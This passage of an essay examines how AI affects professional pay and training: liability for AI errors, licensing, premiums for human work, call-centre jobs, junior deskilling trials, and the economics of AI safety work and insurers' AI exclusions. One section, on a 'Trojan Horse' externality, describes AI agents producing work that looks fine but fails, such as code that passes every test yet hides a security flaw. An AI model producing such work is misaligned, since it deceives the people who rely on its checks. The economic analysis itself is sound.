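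One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to fix when the accident began. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to blaming only them.

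She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The immigration lawyer who signed the brief was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have read the cases. A Delaware lawyer came closer to being in one. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he took responsibility for invented citations in a filing he had received at the last minute. The judge found that he had broken the rules but fined only the other two lawyers involved.

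A reviewer with five minutes per document can't do much to lower the chance of an error, so she carries nearly the same risk as someone who signs without reading. In the example above, that risk is worth $5,000 a brief if half of all errors are discovered. If her employer pays her an ordinary hourly wage, she is providing it with very cheap protection, perhaps without knowing it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or body, two people must usually confirm the match separately. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary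 competence, training and authority.

The Act fines the companies involved, not the employee who oversees the system. It also doesn't require overseers to hold a licence, so it creates jobs without restricting who can take them. Those jobs may not pay well, even if the oversight works, unless competent overseers are scarce. The duties haven't started yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

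### Could a company carry the risk instead?

Companies already carry much of this risk. An employer usually has to pay when an employee's carelessness harms a customer, and many doctors and lawyers have malpractice insurance.

Clients may well prefer a company, because an individual often can't pay. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who owed more than $647,000 in court judgments. Most of it was compensation to former clients in a dispute about a roof, and $7,500 was a penalty for citing four invented cases. She had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing. Ohio's Supreme Court could suspend her indefinitely, but that didn't get the clients their money.

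Christian Catalini, whose model of checking costs appeared earlier, expects companies to sell "liability as a service". He says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* that the companies that profit will be those able to understand and underwrite the risks of AI. If he is right, some of the premium for accountability will go to people who can estimate how often AI fails rather than to the professional who signs.

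Besides the average failure rate, insurers also need to estimate how likely failures are to happen together, because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than about $20 million in a year. If they all come from one flaw in one model, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw shows up, which would bankrupt most insurers. Insurers could therefore have their own reason to require human checks, since people are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

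A company cannot go to prison or lose a licence in an employee's place. Where lawmakers want a person to face those penalties, insurance won't replace that person, though lawmakers can later change the law.

### Licence or skill?

High pay in a licensed profession can come from skill or from rules that keep other people out. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) can help distinguish these causes in law.

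All lawyers have a licence, so it can't explain why some earn far more than others. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, and some charged more than $2,300. In a 2017 survey of one company's customers, the average price of a lawyer was $260 an hour. Some of that gap must reflect skill, which is especially valuable in a lawsuit because the client needs a better lawyer than the other side has. If both sides get the same AI, they will still compete, probably with more work on each side. But some of the gap reflects reputation. Clients find legal work hard to judge even after it is done, so they rely on signs such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school.

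Debt collection lawsuits show how licensing restricts even simple legal help. More than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated. In New York, they can tick boxes on a form. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill it in, but state law reserves legal advice for lawyers, and an appeals court overturned the ruling that had protected the volunteers. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits since 2011 for practising law without a licence. An AI system could easily help with the New York form, but a company that offered one would face the same legal risk.

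Licensing can make a service very expensive without making the licensed person rich. Most people who can't afford a lawyer go without one. In the 2017 survey, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, because they spent so much time finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. Curl and colleagues put their effective earnings at $25 to $40 an hour. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield partly blames rules that stop outsiders from owning law firms, because they keep firms too small to handle these tasks efficiently.

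Two states have tried loosening the rules. Arizona removed its limits on who can own a law firm, and the number of companies it had authorised rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah let companies apply for exemptions, and its regulator received twenty complaints in total. After lobbying by lawyers and business groups, Utah tightened its requirements, and the number of authorised companies fell from 39 to 11. The few complaints suggest that the old rules weren't protecting clients from much, though clients who can't judge legal advice may not know when to complain. A better test would be how lawyers' pay and the quality of the work change in tasks that outsiders are now allowed to do.

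McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that the law maintains a minimum level of demand for professionals such as doctors by requiring a licensed person to take responsibility even when AI is involved. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read even the examinations that the software rated low-risk. If regulators let the software clear those examinations alone, radiologists would lose much of their remaining screening work without becoming any less skilled. Regulators have moved such boundaries before. In the 1960s, American nurses and doctors created the role of nurse practitioner, which let some nurses do work that only doctors had been allowed to do.

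Judges are perhaps the clearest case of the law requiring a person. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI will multiply the volume of American litigation by two to five. That would make a judge's time much more valuable to the people waiting for a decision, but governments set judges' pay and decide how many to appoint. Even spending all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid on the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. Some of the gain could go to private arbitrators, who can raise their fees, but legal scholars disagree about whether American law would allow AI to arbitrate instead.

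### What buyers pay for human work

Customers may want a person even when no law requires one. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments in which people valued products more when they were labeled "handmade", and valued art more when they believed a person had made it, even if the object looked the same. In an experiment by Mandel and Imas, which used auctions designed to reveal what people were really willing to pay, people bid less for art when they believed AI had been involved, and even a little AI involvement lowered their bids a lot.

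These experiments give good evidence that some buyers care where a work came from, but weaker evidence about wages. They mostly concern art and handmade goods, which people often buy partly for the story behind them, whereas few people care who drafted their insurance policy. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that the premium could be high for each piece of work but support few livelihoods.

They also predict that human work will become a status symbol, which some buyers will want more when it has a higher price. They acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented this. A buyer who pays extra for a portrait made by a person may like it better, and would then buy fewer portraits if the price doubled.

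### Certifying human origin

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can recognise it. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for an illustration by a person and $20 for one by AI, but can't tell them apart. If half the illustrations sold as human-made are fakes, she will pay about $60. An illustrator who needs at least $70 for each one stops selling, which leaves only the fakes, and the price falls to $20. A trustworthy certificate that costs $10 would let the illustrator sell for $100 and keep $90.

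This is the basic case for certification, and it seems strong where buyers care and fakes are common. McGurk and Khachaturov want certificates that workers can take from job to job, that outsiders can audit, and that protect workers' privacy. Protecting privacy could be difficult, because the easiest way to prove that a person did the work is to record her doing it, and many people would dislike working under surveillance.

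A certificate also needs a rule for work that people do with AI's help. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether the buyer is paying for a specific person's judgment, attention or responsibility, or whether the human part is incidental. By that standard, a therapist could use AI to write up her notes and still sell human therapy. That seems sensible, but the auction results suggest art buyers may be much stricter.

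Certification excludes AI from the market but still lets other people compete. If plenty of illustrators are willing to work for $70, competition will bring the price of a certified illustration down to about $80, and the illustrator will earn the $70 she needed in the first place. She keeps her trade, which is worth a lot, but earns a premium only if buyers want her work in particular.

### Call centres and sales

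Call centres are a test of whether customers' preference for people protects jobs. *Where will call center workers go*, a forum post, says that consumers strongly prefer to deal with humans and that some companies dismissed their call-centre staff and then rehired them. It also says that a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI.

Because the company pays for customer service calls, it would use AI even if most callers disliked it, as long as few of them left over it. Suppose a call costs the company $5 with a person and 10 cents with AI, and each customer who leaves costs it $300 in profit. If AI drives away one caller in a hundred, the company saves $4.90 a call and loses an average of $3 in profit, so it should switch. If AI drives away two in a hundred, the average loss is $6 a call, and the company should keep its staff.

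Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but from 2009 until then it had never done so. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing.

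The Philippines looks like an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4 percent to 1.68 million. As the article points out, AI may still have displaced some workers, since companies may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI.

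Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes work other than answering calls, and AI may be helping work move to cheaper countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. Neither explanation depends on callers insisting on a person. Other factors can also affect the numbers. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years, and Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that industry leaders blame low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers.

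The jobs people take after leaving are better evidence of what their skills are worth. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it studied moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. If years of dealing with callers had given them a scarce skill, more should have moved to higher pay.

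*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers and 52 AI experts about 844 tasks. Interpersonal skills ranked higher by how much human involvement their tasks need than by what they currently pay, and the reverse was true of analysing information. Shao and colleagues see this as an early sign that interpersonal skills are becoming more important. Their forecast should be treated with caution, because a skill can need a person and still pay badly for decades if enough people have it.

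Sales is more promising, because the company can measure what a person adds by giving some potential customers to salespeople and others to AI, then comparing the orders. If a salesperson brings in an extra $200,000 of profit a year, rival employers have a reason to bid for her. Where almost anyone can enter the trade, as with estate agents, newcomers will probably take most of the gain.

### Why care work can stay badly paid

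McGurk and Khachaturov expect the preference for people to be strongest in care, therapy, education and advice that depends on trust, where the customer is partly buying the attention of someone who has chosen to give it. They accept that people also form emotional bonds with AI companions, but think this happens mostly when no human is available.

Even if families keep insisting on human carers, a carer who has to be in the room can't look after many more people per hour, however good AI becomes. An office worker whose output doubles can earn more while her customers pay less, but a carer can earn more only if somebody pays more for each hour.

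Families who need a human carer often can't afford one. If a daughter earns $200 a day and needs eight hours of care for her father while she works, care at $20 an hour costs $160. At $25 an hour, it costs all $200, so she gains no income by working. Unless the government pays, her wage limits what the carer can earn.

Most care jobs also don't require long training, so higher pay would attract more applicants, including people who had lost office jobs to AI. A carer's most valuable ability may be noticing that a patient is slightly more confused than yesterday, but that ability is hard to prove, so even a good carer may not be able to charge for it. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of this work, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn that even if clients start paying extra for human care, the money may not reach them. An agency that owns the brand and the client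 list could keep most of it.

Teaching has some of the same problems. Parents may want a person who notices when their child has stopped trying, but a public school teacher's pay depends on a budget. A private tutor with a good reputation can raise her price, though. Therapists are in a better position than most carers because they usually need a licence and years of training, and clients often want to stay with the one they know. If AI made human company more valuable, a therapist with a waiting list could soon charge more, while a care assistant would probably have to wait for a staff shortage or a bigger public budget.

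## How will people gain expertise if AI does the beginners' work?

Radiologists and lawyers are scarce partly because they take years to train. They do much of that training on the job, doing routine work for somebody more experienced. In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan describes the traditional deal as routine work in return for mentorship and a path to expertise. AI now does much of that routine work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen well behind their employment in other jobs.

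The skills that people expect to become more valuable, such as judgment and checking AI's work, come largely from practice on beginners' work. If fewer people get that practice, those skills could become scarcer and more expensive even if demand for them doesn't grow, which would benefit the people who already have them but hurt nearly everyone else.

### Paying for lessons with routine work

Suppose a law firm pays a junior lawyer $60,000 a year. She does routine work worth $90,000, and teaching her takes up $30,000 worth of a partner's time, so the firm breaks even. If AI can do the same routine work for $10,000, her work is worth no more than that to the firm. Even if she worked for nothing, the firm would lose $20,000 a year by training her.

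The firm might accept that loss if it could earn the money back later. But once she is trained, a rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her the full market salary. If her firm has to match the offer, it never recovers what it spent.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites evidence that beginners may not gain expertise if AI does their work. At one large American company, younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

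Ide explains that it is difficult for a junior to borrow money to pay for practice-based training, because a lender can't verify what she has learned from a partner and can't repossess it if she fails to repay. So beginners mostly work in exchange for training. Junior investment bankers, for example, routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week. Some of them may just want a prestigious name on their CV, but Ide points to research on early careers that suggests learning is an important reason for the long hours.

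### Learning from weaker mentors

Ide's model shows how automation could damage training even if every beginner still has a job. Each expert runs one project, which needs a fixed amount of routine work. Novices do whatever routine work the machines can't, and each novice eventually becomes as skilled as the expert she works for. If there are as many novices as experts, then

share of experts who take on novices = 1 / (novices needed per project)

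Suppose experts fall into four equal groups, with skill levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4. If each project needs four novices, the experts at level 10 hire all of them, and the whole next generation reaches level 10. If machines take over half of the novices' work, each project needs only two, so half of the novices work for experts at level 8 instead, and the next generation averages 9.

Output rises at first, because machines are better at the routine work and more experts can run projects. The harm comes a generation later, when people who learned from weaker mentors become mentors themselves. Novices would give up more pay to train with a top expert, but in the model the best places already pay nothing, so novices can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less useful.

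The damage disappears if AI also saves the experts' time. If each expert at level 10 could run two projects at once, each would again need four novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but no one has yet tracked where the displaced beginners go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

The basic model also assumes that all routine work teaches equally well, which seems wrong. If AI formats documents and a junior employee spends that time in client meetings instead, she may well learn more.

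*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. If so, there could still be a shortage of experts later, because beginners who rarely sit near an experienced colleague also lose much of their training.

### Lower pay first, higher pay later

Automation can also put beginners off skilled careers when firms are perfectly willing to train them. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model a career in two halves, in which people have to do junior tasks in the first half to qualify for senior tasks in the second. A machine that does junior tasks pulls junior pay down to its own cost. It raises senior pay, because senior workers have more junior work to build on. With the numbers in the paper's main example,

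new senior pay = old senior pay × √(old junior pay / new junior pay)

Suppose juniors used to earn $40,000 a year and seniors $80,000. The last column of the table counts each dollar of senior pay as 80 cents, because beginners have to wait for it.

| Cost saving from automation | Junior pay | Senior pay | Sum | Value to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $104,000 |
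| 10% | $36,000 | $84,300 | $120,300 | $103,500 |
| 30% | $28,000 | $95,600 | $123,600 | $104,500 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $113,100 | $133,100 | $110,500 |

With a 10 percent saving, the career pays slightly more in total but is worth less to a beginner. Someone who had found this career and a job that pays $57,800 at every age equally attractive will now take that job. In the model, pay equals what a worker adds to output, so she adds $115,600 over the two halves of her career instead of $120,300. When the savings are small, enough people make this choice that total output falls in the long run, even though the technology has improved.

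Output rises before it falls, because the economy at first still has all the seniors who trained before the machine arrived. Those seniors do especially well, since they earn the higher senior pay but never had to work for the lower junior pay.

Asriyan and colleagues tested the theory on industrial robots, which they estimate could do 21 percent of junior tasks but only 6 percent of senior ones. In their simulation, robots that cut costs by 30 percent raise output by 2.6 percent. Output would rise by about 3.5 percent if workers cared only about their total lifetime pay, so the effect on careers reduces the gain by about a quarter.

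They also compared American industries. After 1980, employment fell by about 10 percent more in industries where robots' effects were one standard deviation more concentrated on junior tasks. The workforce in those industries also got older, and pay rose faster over a career. These comparisons control for each industry's overall exposure to robots, but other changes, such as competition from imports, could have affected the same industries.

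The saving that matters is what remains after people have checked and corrected AI's work. Counting only the almost free first draft would put document drafting near the bottom of the table, where the career becomes more attractive. The model is therefore most worrying for tasks where AI is good enough to adopt but its work needs a lot of correction.

### What patent lawyers learned in three months

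These models assume that people learn by doing junior work. They don't show what happens to beginners who keep their jobs but do the work with AI.

The best evidence comes from *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. A detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the design. For three months, 90 of the lawyers had an AI writing assistant and 43 did not. They drafted patents for fictional products after about 10 days and again after about 90. At the end, all of them also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Patent attorneys at another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used AI.

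| Task | AI allowed? | Lead of the AI group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days | Yes, for the AI group | 0.34 |
| Drafting after 90 days | Yes, for the AI group | 0.38 |
| Correcting a flawed draft after 90 days | No | 0.32 |

AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. But on the correction task, lawyers with at least seven years' experience were 0.45 standard deviations ahead of similar lawyers who hadn't had AI, while less experienced lawyers had no lead on average. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the juniors had both more high scores and more low ones. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

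The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) describes the AI group's lead on the correction task as the part of its advantage that remained after the researchers took the AI away. That is misleading, because correcting a draft differs from writing one. Nobody in the AI group had to draft a patent without AI at the end, so the trial can't show whether their own drafting got better or worse.

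The finding about juniors is also much less certain than the headlines suggest. Only 24 juniors did the correction task, and only seven of those were in the group without AI, so the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or become much worse. The apparent split in the juniors' scores could easily be due to chance too. By the same rough calculation, the margin for seniors is about 0.5 standard deviations, though adjusting for differences between firms could narrow it.

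Juniors who had worked with AI for three months did about as well as those who had worked without it for the same period, so the lack of a gain doesn't mean that AI stopped them from learning.

The seniors' gain may not reflect better legal judgment. An AI model wrote the flawed draft, so lawyers who had used AI for three months may simply have learned what mistakes it tends to make. That would still be useful to anyone who reviews AI's work for a living.

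The trial's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to recruit up to 350 lawyers and test their corrections at both the start and the end. The trial left out the first test, so it can't show how much any individual improved. About a third of each group also dropped out before the correction task. Google built the tool, paid for the trial and employs six of the seven authors, although the finding that beginners gained no skill from the tool is unfavorable to it.

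Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-written patents in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. If AI drafting becomes normal, juniors will have to learn to correct patents without having written many.

### Programmers, law students and doctors

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found clearer signs of harm in a 2026 experiment at Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers to use a programming library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write or fix the code. But Shen and Tamkin didn't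 control how people used the assistant, and the engineers who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

In a randomised trial, however, law students who used AI early in a piece of legal work did better later, even after losing access to it, which surprised the researchers. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota discusses the trial in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The early stage included gathering legal materials, so AI may have helped students understand the law before they had to apply it, or they may just have had better notes to work from. Schwarcz is more worried about students using AI to revise their analysis.

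These results are compatible if the effect on learning depends on what AI replaced. The engineers were supposed to learn how the library worked, but many left that to the assistant. The law students still had to apply the rules without help.

Experts can lose skill as well. A 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

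Experienced doctors seemed to get worse, while experienced lawyers seemed to get better. One possible reason is that the colonoscopy software marks the growth on the screen, so the doctor no longer has to search as hard, while the lawyer still had to read and judge the text the patent assistant produced.

### Which uses of AI teach anything?

A beginner learns most from AI if she still does the part of the work she is trying to learn. A junior lawyer who wants to recognise dangerous clauses can let AI collect similar contracts and explain unfamiliar terms. But she should mark the clauses that worry her before she sees which ones AI would flag, because otherwise she mainly practises agreeing with it.

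Wanting to judge carefully may not be enough to keep people from relying too much on AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. People suspended judgment 35 percent of the time without AI, but only 1 percent of the time with it. Rewarding accuracy made people with AI more cautious, but still far less cautious than those without it.

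*The Capability Transfer* argues that good advice from AI makes it harder for beginners to gain expertise. If AI is usually right, it makes sense for a beginner to defer to it every time, but one who always defers never gets the practice that would make her an expert. Telling juniors to think critically about AI's answers won't help much, because overruling those answers would often make their work worse. They need to do some work without AI, even though it's slower and the result may be worse.

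Employers also need to test what juniors can do without AI. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) suggests asking an employee to explain the reasoning behind a draft, or to review an example before she consults the AI assistant. The patent trial didn't test whether these exercises help people learn, but they would at least show a manager whether a junior understands the work she hands in.

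Good output can hide a lack of learning. The Signal describes a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University, who each spent 45 minutes on a business case. Students without help scored an average of 2.09 on a five-point scale, and access to ChatGPT added 0.86 points. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores. A firm that judged its trainees by these scores would conclude that ChatGPT had taught them more than the training had.

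### Tutors and simulators

Optimists reply that AI can give beginners better practice than the work it takes away. This is plausible, since nobody designed routine work to be a good education. A young litigator may wait months for a chance to question a witness under oath, but a simulator could offer her a new witness every day and immediately show her what she missed. It could also include rare cases that most lawyers never see.

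Companies have started to build training simulators. The Signal mentions a tax simulator at KPMG, a rebuilt audit training scheme at Deloitte, and DepoSim, which six firms are testing. As of September 2026, the published results covered only how satisfied trainees were, and nobody had shown that people who practised on these simulators did better at real work.

The Signal also cites the patent trial as a warning that simulators may not work for beginners, who lack the foundation to learn from AI. The evidence for this is weak because so few juniors took the test and because the patent assistant was a writing tool. A system designed to withhold the answer until the trainee has tried could work much better.

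A more serious problem is that an AI system able to simulate a case and mark the trainee's response can probably do much of the job itself. The skills that AI teaches best may therefore be among the first to lose their market value. If AI tutors work well, plenty of people will be able to check contracts, but the larger supply will lower their pay.

Learning from a mentor should keep its advantage longest where nobody can say exactly what the right answer was. A partner who has watched clients for twenty years can tell a junior that a particular client will settle if they wait a week. That judgment is hard to build into a simulator unless someone has recorded the behavior of many similar clients.

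### Who would pay for training?

Beginners could pay for more of their own training by accepting lower wages. But minimum-wage laws limit how far pay can fall, and most people can't afford to work for almost nothing for several years. Training would then go disproportionately to people with rich parents, who aren't necessarily the ones who would learn most from a good mentor.

Firms will pay to train people if they can keep them. This is easier for firms that dominate their local market, and for firms with unusual methods, whose juniors are worth less to rivals. A small firm that teaches widely useful skills has the least reason to train anyone, even though those skills are worth the most to the economy.

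When firms charged clients for a junior's hours, the clients unintentionally paid for some of the junior's training. They have little reason to pay for those hours once AI can do the work. Google paid the lawyers in the patent trial their usual hourly rates for time spent on the test tasks, but few clients want to fund research into how their lawyers learn.

Whether governments should step in depends on which model is closer to the truth. In Ide's model, the best experts have too little reason to take on novices, because they don't receive the income those novices will later earn. That is a good argument for subsidising places with strong mentors. But a subsidy for hiring beginners anywhere might not solve the problem, since beginners in that model already have jobs. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, markets work perfectly, and any policy that prevents the fall in output makes some current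 workers worse off, though a government might still choose such a policy to benefit future workers.

So far, some of the biggest corporate training commitments are in the skilled trades, not in the professions where AI is taking over beginners' work. Data-centre construction is a large part of the reason. The Signal reports a $250 million commitment from a coalition led by the Lowe's Foundation, and puts combined corporate pledges at nearly $1 billion for about 1.5 million workers. That averages less than $700 per worker, which wouldn't pay for much of an apprenticeship.

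In the professions, expectations about AI may discourage training more than poaching does. By the patent trial's definition, a lawyer hired straight out of law school in 2026 becomes senior in 2033. If the partners expect AI to do most senior work by then, they won't want to pay for seven years of training, even if she promises never to leave. If they are wrong, they will have to compete for the few experienced lawyers whom others trained, and pay a great deal for them.

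## Will markets pay for the people that safe deployment needs?

A law firm has good reason to pay for experienced lawyers because it would lose clients without them. Companies have less reason to pay for work that mainly protects strangers, which includes much of the work that makes AI safe to use.

Evaluators test models for dangerous behavior before release. Auditors, ideally outsiders, check whether the company does what it says it does. Monitors watch systems already in use, and incident responders limit the damage when one goes wrong. Maintainers look after software that other people rely on, and now have to fix the flaws AI finds in it. Few people can do these jobs well, but those who benefit from the work often aren't the ones hiring.

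### A worthwhile check that nobody buys

Suppose a company uses AI for a job that has a 5 percent chance of causing a $2,000 loss. An expert can check the job for $30, which cuts the chance to 1 percent. Society gains $80 from the check, since that is how much the expected loss falls, so it is clearly worth $30. But the company compares the $30 with its own gain, which is

fall in the chance of a loss × part of the loss the company bears

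If the company bears $400 of the loss and other people bear the rest, it gains only 0.04 × $400 = $16 from the check, so it skips it. It pays for the check only if it bears at least $750 of the loss. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside the transaction an externality, because prices don't include it.

A company that bears $400 of the loss won't pay more than $16 for the check, however scarce checkers are. If it bore the whole loss, it would pay up to $80.

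Competition makes it hard for a conscientious company to pay for the check anyway. Including the company's share of expected losses, each job costs $34 with the check and $20 without it, so a rival that skips the check can charge $14 less. Customers might pay the difference if they could see that the work was safer. But ten jobs will all go well 60 percent of the time without checks and 90 percent with them, so customers can learn little from a short track record.

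Cheap AI checkers can make the problem worse. Suppose a $1 AI check cuts the chance of a $2,000 loss from 5 to 3 percent. An expert who then cuts it to 1 percent still adds $40 of benefit to society, more than her $30 fee. But the company will now hire her only if it would bear at least $1,500 of the loss.

### Work that only looks finished

Catalini, Hui and Wu, whose model of checking costs appeared earlier, call their version the "Trojan Horse" externality. They measure it as

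(1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work that people can afford to check) × amount of work agents do

where alignment, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents do what people want. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, people can check 60 percent of it and alignment is 0.9, then 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours of work look fine but fail to do what people wanted.

Catalini and colleagues contrast this with pollution. Nobody confuses a steelworks' smoke with its steel, but bad AI work looks just like good AI work until something breaks. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw. By the time anyone discovers the flaw, the company that wrote the program has already collected the savings.

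The formula probably overstates the problem, because it assumes companies choose at random which work to leave unchecked. A sensible company checks its riskiest work first. The formula also combines bad work that hurts buyers with bad work that hurts outsiders. Markets are much more likely to fix the first kind, because buyers, unlike outsiders, can go elsewhere next time.

Catalini and colleagues usefully distinguish work that is too expensive to check from work that nobody can check at any price, for example because the results take decades to appear. If companies had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would hire more checkers for the first kind of work. For the second, they could only use less AI or pay for research into new ways of checking.

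### Who pays for safety work now

AI companies pay some of these people very well. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on the most severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. One senior post is weak evidence of what ordinary evaluators earn, but there is a reason to expect high pay more generally. Catalini and colleagues point out that safety research draws on the same scarce people as work to make models more capable, so an AI company that wants a good safety researcher has to match what she could earn by building models.

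A safety worker's salary mostly reflects what other employers would pay for her skills, not how much harm she prevents. If AI companies undervalue safety, they may create too few safety jobs rather than underpay the people who hold them.

Governments have more reason to care about outsiders, but they usually pay less. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, with an initial £100 million, to test leading models. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what the same people could earn at a leading AI company. The institute therefore depends partly on people willing to earn less.

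Outside firms also sell AI assurance, which includes tests, audits and certificates for AI systems. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country sold such services and employed about 12,600 people, although only 84 of them specialised in AI assurance. So a market exists, but these figures don't show how many customers want to find problems rather than just get a certificate.

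### Insurers try to avoid the risk

Insurers that cover AI's mistakes would want good checking, but so far many seem to prefer not to cover them. According to the law firm Fenwick, the organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes three versions, which insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

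*Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that by April at least six other large insurers had filed AI exclusions of their own with state regulators. Two agencies at Lloyd's of London were selling cover for the risks those insurers had excluded.

Insurers can file an exclusion without using it, and in July nobody knew how many policies contained one. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, argues that companies can still claim for many AI losses under their existing policies. But insurers have a reason to worry. Carrier Management cites a study that found American lawsuits involving AI rose 137 percent from 2024 to 2025. The data came from Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so benefits when companies are nervous.

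An AI exclusion can increase demand for checkers. Suppose a company is liable for $750 of the $2,000 loss. If an insurer covers that for a flat premium, checking saves the company nothing. If the insurer excludes AI, the company bears the $750 itself, and the $30 check becomes barely worth buying.

This works only if companies know about the exclusion. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says most companies haven't bought AI insurance. Many have lost cover for AI without noticing. Kenneally's company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, so she has something to sell, but it is easy to believe that few managers read the exclusions in a renewed policy.

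Skilled people would gain more if insurers covered AI and charged less to companies that check it well. To set those prices, insurers would need data on past failures and staff who can tell good checking from bad.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In software security, AI has made one part of safety work cheap, but nobody has arranged to pay for the rest. Much of the software that companies depend on is open source, so anyone can use it for free. Many open-source projects have no reliable funding, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). A flaw in one of them can harm millions of people who have never heard of it. For example, AI found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use.

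In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find such flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. These were the totals on November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
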